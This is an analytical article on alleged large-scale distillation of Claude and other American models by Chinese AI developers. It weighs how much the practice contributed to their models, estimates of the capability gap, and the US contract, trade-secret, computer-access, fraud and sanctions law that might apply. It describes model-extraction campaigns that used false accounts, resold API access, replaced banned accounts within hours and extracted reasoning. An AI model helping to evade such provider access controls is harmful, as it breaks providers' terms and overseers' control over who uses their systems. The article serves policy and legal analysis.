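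Two researchers who train models think distillation explains much less of the progress. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February) that he would not call it "a crucial factor" in the later stages of Chinese companies' training. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers it "far from being the primary driver". Both know distillation first-hand, but they also have a stake in its reputation, since Beren's company, Zyphra, trains on other models' outputs and Lambert's team did the same for Olmo 3. Toner, who doesn't build models, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor, though public information did not show how significant it was.

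Distillation is only one way Chinese developers benefit from American work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also lists smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and purchased training environments. It describes distillation's influence as "plausibly significant", but distillation could still be a modest part of a large American contribution.

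### Where another model's answers help

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which uses by far the most text, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning continue this training with smaller amounts of better material, such as worked solutions, and reinforcement learning comes last.

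Another model's answers are most useful in the middle of this process. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that these answers give the student model its first examples of how to reason, typically in response to about a million prompts. They help most when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field. His example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

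Reinforcement learning depends much less on a teacher, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, and a developer can't use another model's attempts instead. Beren says the big jumps in ability now come from this stage. In his experience, developers are held back by a lack of varied practice tasks and of automatic checks that the model can't cheat. A teacher can grade the attempts, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek, but Lambert thinks this was a minor experiment because it involved few exchanges.

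Another model's answers help even less with pretraining a very large model. Moonshot needed chips, engineers and reliable software to train a model of K3's size, whatever it later added from Claude. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told the German broadcaster DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

However, an American model can also contribute to all these stages by doing some of the engineering. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, and to advance its research on model architecture. Z.AI had Claude write practice tasks, solutions and tests. These are close to the bottlenecks that Beren describes. None of this is distillation, since Alibaba's engineers were using Claude much as any software company would. But a company that lost access to Claude would lose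 this help as well as the training data.

### How far 151 million exchanges go

Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. In his February post, Lambert estimated 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for earlier campaigns. At those rates, Alibaba's total would be

$$151 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 \approx 1.5 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

at the low end and 3.8 trillion at the high end. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the generation it released in 2025, gives about 36 trillion tokens for pretraining. The exchanges would therefore amount to between 4 and 10 per cent of that.

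This is probably a large overestimate for a campaign aimed at programming agents, because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. If a task takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests together carry 1.275 million tokens, or 25,500 per exchange, but the finished transcript has only 50,000, or 1,000 per exchange. If only finished transcripts are counted, Alibaba collected about 151 billion tokens, equal to 0.4 per cent of Qwen3's pretraining tokens. The security agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also suggests a figure nearer 1,000 tokens per exchange than 10,000, although they may not have meant it so precisely.

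The 0.4 per cent figure is also misleading, because it understates the campaign's potential importance. Developers use most of these answers in fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion to distil its own R1 into smaller models, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Alibaba discarded nine-tenths of its 151 billion tokens, the remaining 15 billion would still be nearly four times DeepSeek's total. Claude could therefore have supplied most of a Qwen model's worked examples of reasoning, even if it supplied only a tiny share of the total training data.

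### What students gain in experiments

Early attempts to imitate closed models were less successful than they seemed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the results competitive with ChatGPT. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's style without much of its knowledge, and more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

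In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so they more likely taught Qwen to work through problems at length using what it had already learned in pretraining.

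*s1* only seems to contradict Lambert's view that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect. The student model in *s1* had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek had been training its own reasoning models for over a year. The same examples help a developer much less if its model already reasons at length.

More recent experiments show how much the starting model matters. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3.43 per cent when it trained on questions and answers without traces. Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model scores about 78 per cent, so the traces probably brought out ability that the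 model already had. On the harder MATH benchmark, the model reached only 12 to 16 per cent with traces, compared with 11 per cent without them.

Without reasoning traces, a student model that starts with higher scores may hardly improve. In one run in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 1,000 answers from a much larger Llama model. Its score rose from 67.25 to 68.68 per cent on GSM8K and from 32.6 to 34.0 per cent on a 500-question version of MATH. The MATH gain amounts to seven questions and could easily be chance.

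DeepSeek compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning in its R1 paper, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for both. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0 per cent on AIME, while training on R1's answers brought it to 72.6 per cent, not far below R1's 79.8. Distillation therefore helped the small model far more than the reinforcement learning DeepSeek gave it. A distilled model's performance still depended on its size, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 28.9 per cent.

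A distilled model can perform nearly as well as its teachers on a narrow task. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the combined scores of five leading models, which predicted what readers of a document would pay attention to. The Qwen model kept 90 per cent of the five models' advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best single model among them.

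Student models copy their teachers' behaviour less evenly on tasks that take many steps. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 attempts at programming problems by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by a student model trained on Claude's outputs. The student used all the same kinds of action but varied them less. Its successful attempts imitated Claude only slightly more closely than its failed ones, sharing 20.4 per cent of Claude's patterns of tool use compared with 19.3 per cent.

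The best model is not always the best teacher. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites studies in which larger teachers did not produce better students, and Lambert says developers of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. This weakens the assumption that a Chinese company needs the latest Claude, since an older or smaller model may work better.

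### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek answered the accusation about OpenAI's models when it published the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that V3, the model on which R1 was built, was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 might therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining, when developers typically use their best data.

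The paper went through peer review, but reviewers question authors about their methods and don't audit a company's training files. The denial also conflicts with the security agencies' claim that DeepSeek used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for R1 and V3.

Stronger evidence comes from R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 during that training. Beren takes this as proof that a laboratory can develop reasoning without a teacher model, although R1-Zero was less efficient to train and behaved oddly. R1-Zero did not start entirely free of American influence, since it was built on V3, whose training data included some of OpenAI's answers from the web. But those answers can't account for most of the rise, because V3 had already been trained on them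 when it scored 15.6 per cent.

### Savings in computing power

Epoch AI asks how far distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

Models tend to improve by similar steps each time their developers multiply computing power by the same factor, so it makes sense to measure the handicap on a logarithmic scale. If distillation makes a company's computing power go $m$ times as far, the share of a tenfold handicap that it removes is

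$$\frac{\log m}{\log 10}$$

This is 30 per cent if $m$ is 2, 48 per cent if it is 3 and 70 per cent if it is 5. If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation could offset at least half the chip shortage, which is much closer to Washington's view than to Beren's.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for a saving of "several times" is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models do nearly as well as the larger models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But OpenAI has full access to its teacher models and wants a smaller model, whereas Moonshot sees only Claude's text output and is trying to build a model that competes with it. Moonshot's saving is probably smaller, especially since distillation doesn't replace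 K3's pretraining.

### What developers could use instead

Losing answers from American models would matter less if Chinese companies had good substitutes. Beren points out that American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for worked solutions by human experts. He sees no reason why Chinese developers couldn't hire their own experts. They prefer to use models, which are much cheaper and easier to manage than people.

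Chinese developers can also train their models on the output of other Chinese models. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a system to write reasoning traces in the style of the student's own model family, using only examples from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow this. In two comparisons with the questions and answers held fixed, students trained on these traces scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the teacher's own traces. If Qwen learned some of its reasoning from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a student of Qwen would still benefit indirectly from Claude.

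Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cutoff from distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most. Large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's device records. If so, distillation may explain much more of the progress at an independent laboratory such as Moonshot than at ByteDance, and a single figure for all of China would hide the difference.

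### Campaign size and model quality

The Chinese companies that collected the most answers, by Anthropic's figures from the spring and summer, did not have the best models. This suggests that distillation may not be the core of their work. Dividing each company's exchanges by the days Anthropic counted gives about 1.6 million a day for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Z.AI and 20,000 for Xiaomi. The strongest Chinese open-weight models of the summer were Moonshot's K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

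In February, Anthropic accused MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its models through millions of exchanges, but did not mention Z.AI. Two months later, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 scored 1,534 on a web programming leaderboard and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 1,529, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max*. On that leaderboard's rating scale, a five-point lead means voters would prefer GLM about 50.7 per cent of the time.

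This is weak evidence against the "core" claim, because five companies are too few to establish a pattern. Answers collected in July could only improve later models, and Z.AI may have been using other providers or avoiding detection in February. The companies also differ in staff, chips and skill at turning answers into good training data. The figures do show that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained from them.

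### How far behind Chinese models are

Before K3, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). More recent estimates come from Epoch AI, the US testing centre CAISI, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. Three news reports give the gap as a percentage: *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026), *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026).

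| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 and public closed models, at release | 95 days |
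| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Caixin Global, citing Stanford | Top US and Chinese models, April 2026 report | 2.7% |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | US and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | Top US and Chinese models, October 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages sound like near parity, but a small percentage can correspond to several months. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by a Washington think tank, puts Fable 5 at 163 on a capability index and K3 at 158, a difference of about 3 per cent. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, five points take

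$$\frac{163 - 158}{14} \times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

The estimates in months differ partly because they cover different models and tests. CAISI's estimate included two tests whose questions developers could not have seen, which makes it harder to raise a model's score by preparing for familiar benchmarks. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

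Distillation alone doesn't easily explain how the gap has changed. By SCSP's approximate reading of the index, China was 26 points behind in September 2023 and three behind in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap then widened to nine points by November 2025. The security agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap grew during the first year of it. Earlier distillation may have gone unreported, and American laboratories may have sped up in 2025. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that "convergence does not establish causation".

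K3's uneven results also have more than one possible explanation. It scored 1,679 on a front-end programming leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5's 1,631, but only about 39 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest leading models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That is plausible, since American models often refuse cyber requests, and a model trained on their outputs can't learn from answers they never gave. But Moonshot may just have spent more effort on programming, which customers pay for.

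### What data would settle the share

The best test would use a company's own files. Alibaba could take a Qwen model saved right after pretraining and fine-tune it twice, once with Claude's answers and once with answers from Chinese models or human experts. If both versions then received the same amount of reinforcement learning, the difference in their scores would show how much Claude had added. Removing Claude's answers without replacing them would exaggerate its contribution.

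Outsiders can attempt a rougher test of distillation's contribution when a developer publishes a model's weights from before fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did with V3. They could fine-tune those weights on data of known origin and see how close the result comes to the company's finished model. Any remaining difference would reflect the developer's skill and extra computing power as well as any training on American models' answers, so it would only set an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

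Detection methods such as the one in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* test for signs that a student model was trained on a particular teacher's text. A positive result would be valuable evidence against a company that denied such training, but would not show that the training had improved the model.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation gives "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it published no figures. It could also help others judge whether the result applies to a company like Moonshot by disclosing which student models it used, how many exchanges it trained them on, and how they scored before and after training.

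Tighter limits on access to American models offer an imperfect natural experiment. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If they do, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. Comparing companies that lost access at different times would help, but Anthropic would have to publish when its bans took effect.

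## Whether training on a rival's outputs breaks the law

CNN's report on the September advisory, carried by Egypt Independent as *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), described an allegation of stolen trade secrets. Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that US officials said the Chinese companies had copied American laboratories' intellectual property. According to the Reuters review that AsiaOne carried in November, however, distillation "is not illegal".

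Reuters is right about the technique, since no US law forbids training one model on another's answers in itself. According to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026), the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the teacher model and on the contracts and statutes that limit this access. "IP theft" is a contested description because a developer can break the law without taking any intellectual property, which covers copyrights, patents and trade secrets. Breaking a contract or giving a false name on a sign-up form does not count as taking intellectual property.

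### Breach of contract

Contract law fits the allegations most closely. California law governs OpenAI's terms for most customers outside Europe. It requires a company suing for breach of contract to prove that it had a contract with the defendant, that it kept its own side of the contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused a loss.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to extract answers automatically or to use them to develop competing models. API customers accept a separate agreement, whose May 2025 version made two exceptions to the ban on competing models. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, such as spam filters, if they did not share those models with others, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. The same version prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks" and the sale of API keys. A newer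 version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Reuters reported in November that OpenAI still restricted competing models, with exceptions.

Anthropic's commercial customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service" without its approval, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas. They also may not resell Claude or help anyone else do either. These terms cover resellers well but are less useful against SenseTime, which allegedly bought some of its training material from data vendors. A company can buy transcripts without accessing Claude or accepting Anthropic's terms.

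A Chinese developer's best defence is that it never agreed to the contract. Guan points out in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that contract terms bind only the parties to them. If a reseller opens Anthropic accounts under false names and sells the access to Moonshot, the reseller has broken the contract. To hold Moonshot liable, Anthropic would have to show that the reseller was acting for Moonshot or that Moonshot deliberately induced the breach. Proving inducement would require showing that Moonshot knew about the terms, which may not be difficult if the company tried to hide its identity.

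Guan also mentions pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on it to dismiss claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which had scraped public posts by X's users. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright in material it did not own. A Chinese developer could make the same argument about Claude's answers. Anthropic could reply that enforcing a promise about how customers use a paid service is different from objecting to the copying of public web pages.

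Proving a loss is also difficult, because the provider was usually paid for its answers and would have to show how many customers it lost to a model trained on them. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous year. The limit did not apply to wilful misconduct, which OpenAI would allege against anyone using thousands of false accounts.

An American company that won a claim could still have trouble collecting the money. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, though the company can ask a court for an order to stop abuse of its services. Arbitration could help OpenAI in China, which has joined the international convention on enforcing arbitration awards but has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments. Chinese courts can still refuse to enforce an award on grounds of public policy, and the Ministry of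 Commerce has already called some American companies' terms "unfair". An American company would have a better chance of collecting from Alibaba than from Moonshot, because Alibaba has much more business outside China.

### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a laboratory would have to prove that it owns a copyright and that the defendant copied the protected expression. Anthropic probably does not own a copyright in Claude's answers, because US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the result, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. The office also rejected the argument that Congress should change the law to counter foreign competition, including foreign distillation of American models.

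Even if someone contributed enough to an answer to count as its author, that person would normally be the customer. OpenAI also assigns to its customers any rights it has in the output, and Anthropic does the same in its commercial terms, according to ConductAtlas. A laboratory that sued over copied answers might therefore be suing the only party with a claim to own them. A customer can own an answer and still be bound by a promise not to train a competing model on it, but breaking that promise would breach the contract without being theft of the answer.

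Copyright also protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself or a method. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, because the developer studies how the model behaves without copying its code or weights. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. A laboratory could have a better claim over text its own staff wrote, such as the hidden instructions that accompany a customer's request, but those instructions are not what Chinese developers allegedly wanted.

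In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reaches the same conclusion about copyright and also rules out patents. Distillation does not in itself copy a patented implementation or carry out a patented method, and he notes that the leading laboratories have not claimed that it does. He opposes giving the laboratories new property rights in their models' answers because these rights would let them control later uses of text they didn't write.

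### Trade secrets

Most of the serious disagreement is about trade secrets. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A company that sues must show that the defendant used "improper means" to get the information, or knew or should have known that someone else had. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means but expressly allows reverse engineering. A carmaker, for example, may buy a competitor's engine, take it apart and learn from it.

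Claude's weights easily qualify as a trade secret, but distillation doesn't obtain them. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary answers are hard to call secret when anyone with an account can request them. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler is more open to a trade-secret claim. She describes a theory in which the secret is the whole of what the model has learned. The laboratory lets customers use this knowledge through a controlled service but never releases the model. On this theory, a developer that collects millions of answers is taking something the laboratory chose to keep, rather than studying a product it has bought.

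The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life insurance premiums and let the public request quotes from it on a website. The defendants used software to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many quotes could be improper even though no single quote was a secret. It compared using the software to taking an aerial photograph of something visible only from above. It later upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's trade secret.

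Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because Compulife's secret was a proprietary database and the case also involved alleged copying of software code. His distinction is persuasive. By collecting enough quotes, the defendants obtained a usable copy of much of Compulife's database. A developer with a hundred million of Claude's answers doesn't have a copy of Claude, only material for training a different model that may resemble Claude in some skills. Anthropic would also have to tell the court exactly which secret the developer had taken, and "capabilities" is probably too vague an answer.

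The alleged extraction was also slower. The defendants in *Compulife* collected about 124 quotes a second, while Anthropic's figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges between May and July, works out at about 19 a second. Companies sell APIs so that software can send requests faster than any person could type, so the false accounts are better evidence of improper means than the volume. The accounts got round the limits on who could use Claude and how much, and opening them involved misrepresentation.

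Claude's reasoning may be the best candidate for a trade secret. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete reasoning that the provider keeps private, but he saw no evidence of this. In September Anthropic alleged that Alibaba and Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning for training. The trade-secret claim is considerably stronger if they obtained the reasoning that Anthropic hides from customers, and not just an explanation that Claude wrote on request.

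A successful claim could also affect American users of Chinese models. Tishler imagines a startup that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the developer had distilled it in breach of another company's terms. The startup could be liable if it "had reason to know" that someone had obtained a trade secret improperly. After the September advisory, a startup that uses one of the named companies' models can hardly claim to be unaware of the accusation. But an accusation isn't proof, and it is unclear how the rule applies to a secret that has supposedly passed into weights anyone can download.

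### When economic espionage requires a foreign government

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, only one of which requires a link to a foreign government. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organisation it substantially controls. An individual can face up to 15 years in prison. For theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant meant to benefit anyone other than the owner and intended or knew that the offence would harm the owner.

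A private company such as Moonshot does not count as part of the Chinese government just because it is based in China. Showing that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns, as the security agencies allege, would not be enough either, because the crime depends on what the defendant knew or intended. An engineer's message about collecting Claude's answers for a model that the army had ordered would be much better evidence.

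Both crimes normally require a trade secret, so prosecutors would face the same difficulty as a company that sued. The 2022 sanctions law that Wildeford and Bearman want the government to use also requires a trade secret, and they concede that applying the law to distillation would be a novel interpretation.

### Access to computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access, whether or not the information is a trade secret. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for an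 improper purpose.

A customer who opens a Claude account honestly and trains a rival model on Claude's answers is in much the same position. The customer has broken Anthropic's terms but has seen only answers they were entitled to receive.

Sokhansanj argues that once a provider has banned a customer, returning with a false account or misrepresented credentials may break the law. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a state website to obtain protected records. A 2016 case is perhaps closer to distillation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. According to Just Security, operators replaced accounts within hours of Anthropic banning them, which suggests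 that they knew they were unwelcome.

A Chinese developer could argue that these accounts were not stolen. The defendants in *Cuomo* used other people's details to reach records that were closed to them, whereas a distiller typically gets its own working key, even if it lies to get one. The developer could add that Anthropic banned a reseller's account but never told the developer itself to stay away. Anthropic's general refusal to serve Chinese companies partly counters this argument, but a court might treat that refusal as just another contract term.

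Anthropic could sue under the same law if the intrusions cost it at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating them. Just Security says computer-access charges may be a more direct fit than trade-secret charges, but that prosecutors would struggle to enforce any indictment against people in China.

### Fraud

False names and locations suggest fraud. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendant used electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through lies that mattered to the victim. A false location mattered to Anthropic because it would have refused the sale had it known the true one.

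A developer that paid for every token would now have a weak defence in arguing that Anthropic lost nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a fraudster need not intend to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer obtained property, and could point to the answers or the computing time that produced them. The developer would reply that Anthropic lost only the right to choose its customers, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat such rights as property. A reseller that paid with stolen card details would be much easier to prosecute, since it would have obtained a paid service with someone else's money.

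Resellers are also easier to reach in civil cases. Wildeford and Bearman recommend that American laboratories sue the proxy services that sell access. Courts may be able to reach some of these services even when they cannot reach the Chinese customers. To hold a customer such as Moonshot responsible for fraud, a laboratory or prosecutor would need evidence that the customer knew how the reseller had obtained the accounts.

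### No case yet

By early December 2026, no American laboratory was publicly known to have sued a Chinese developer over distillation, and US prosecutors had announced no charges for it. Sarah Tishler knew of no published court decision directly on the subject. When the New York Times asked her in June whether distillation was illegal, she said it was unclear, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

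Related lawsuits have not resolved the question. Sokhansanj mentions one that claimed jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, was misappropriation of trade secrets, but the parties settled before a court ruled on the claim. In 2025 the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi, a customer that had allegedly used its licensed data to build a competing AI product. The claims included breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, according to the law firm Proskauer. Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to prevent this use. A ruling could show how courts treat a customer that becomes a competitor, though the case concerns a database rather than a model's answers.

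In an export-control case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced American AI technology to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Export rules specify which hardware is restricted and which countries need a licence to receive it, but no rule mentions Claude's answers.

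Several of these theories would be hard to prove. Developers also use rival models to test their own, and Tishler notes that testing and distillation can produce very similar traffic. Elon Musk testified this year that his company xAI had "partly" distilled the models of its rival OpenAI, and called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A Chinese defendant could say that it was only testing. An American laboratory would probably need the defendant's internal files to disprove this, but Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval.

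In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service, Just Security reported. His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly cover the practice.

### The comparison with American companies' training data

After Anthropic's February accusations, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security. Gizmodo discussed Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba alongside a lawsuit in which publishers said they had received "not a cent" of the value that AI products had created. Court decisions on American companies' own training can help show whether there is a double standard in the law.

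In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that this defence did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, though he warned that such copying would often be illegal. In July 2026 a court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026).

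Alsup thus judged the training separately from how Anthropic had obtained the books. If the same distinction were applied to Moonshot, training on Claude's answers would probably be lawful and using false accounts possibly unlawful, so the two companies would be held to a similar standard. The authors had a stronger copyright case against Anthropic than Anthropic has against Moonshot, because the books, unlike Claude's answers, were written by people.

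Anthropic's advantage over the authors is in contract law, because its customers accept its terms when they open an account, whereas the authors had no agreement with Anthropic. But Just Security acknowledges that AI companies may also have broken websites' terms when they collected training data. If a court enforced Anthropic's ban on training competing models, website owners could try to use the precedent against Anthropic, although they would have to show that its software had accepted their terms.

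The 2025 decisions are less secure than they may look, because both judges relied partly on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the authors' books. Tishler describes a later experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books left out of the fine-tuning.

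On 29 September 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a legal search tool on them, The Rio Times reported. The case resembles the complaint against Moonshot, since ROSS used a rival's work to build a competing product. But Westlaw's editors wrote the summaries, so copyright could protect them, and the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. Anthropic can cite the decision to show that judges care about competition with the source, but it would still need a copyright in Claude's answers. The ruling may be more useful to news publishers, who own copyright in their articles. Their combined lawsuit with authors against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright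 Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

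## Sanctions on the developers

The US government can penalise a Chinese developer without proving theft, fraud or breach of contract in court. Its main economic sanctions rest on national security findings that officials make themselves, often from secret evidence. This lets them act faster than a court, but they can also put off a decision for as long as they like, as they did with DeepSeek.

### What the Entity List restricts

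The Commerce Department can list a foreign company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security calls this a relatively low threshold. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that the decision is made by a committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so Washington can't easily promise to delist a developer that stops distilling.

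Commerce usually refuses licences for exports to a listed company, but the restriction does not cover what the company sends out. An American who downloads K3's weights exports nothing to Moonshot, so a listing would not by itself stop anyone from downloading or running the model. The January 2025 listing of Z.AI did not stop Hugging Face from using Z.AI's GLM-5.2 model this July. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

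A listing also does little to restrict rented computing power. Just Security describes Chinese companies that used American cloud providers through intermediaries, trained models in South-East Asia, or physically carried training data to data centres abroad. The November rule on overseas chips addresses some of this.

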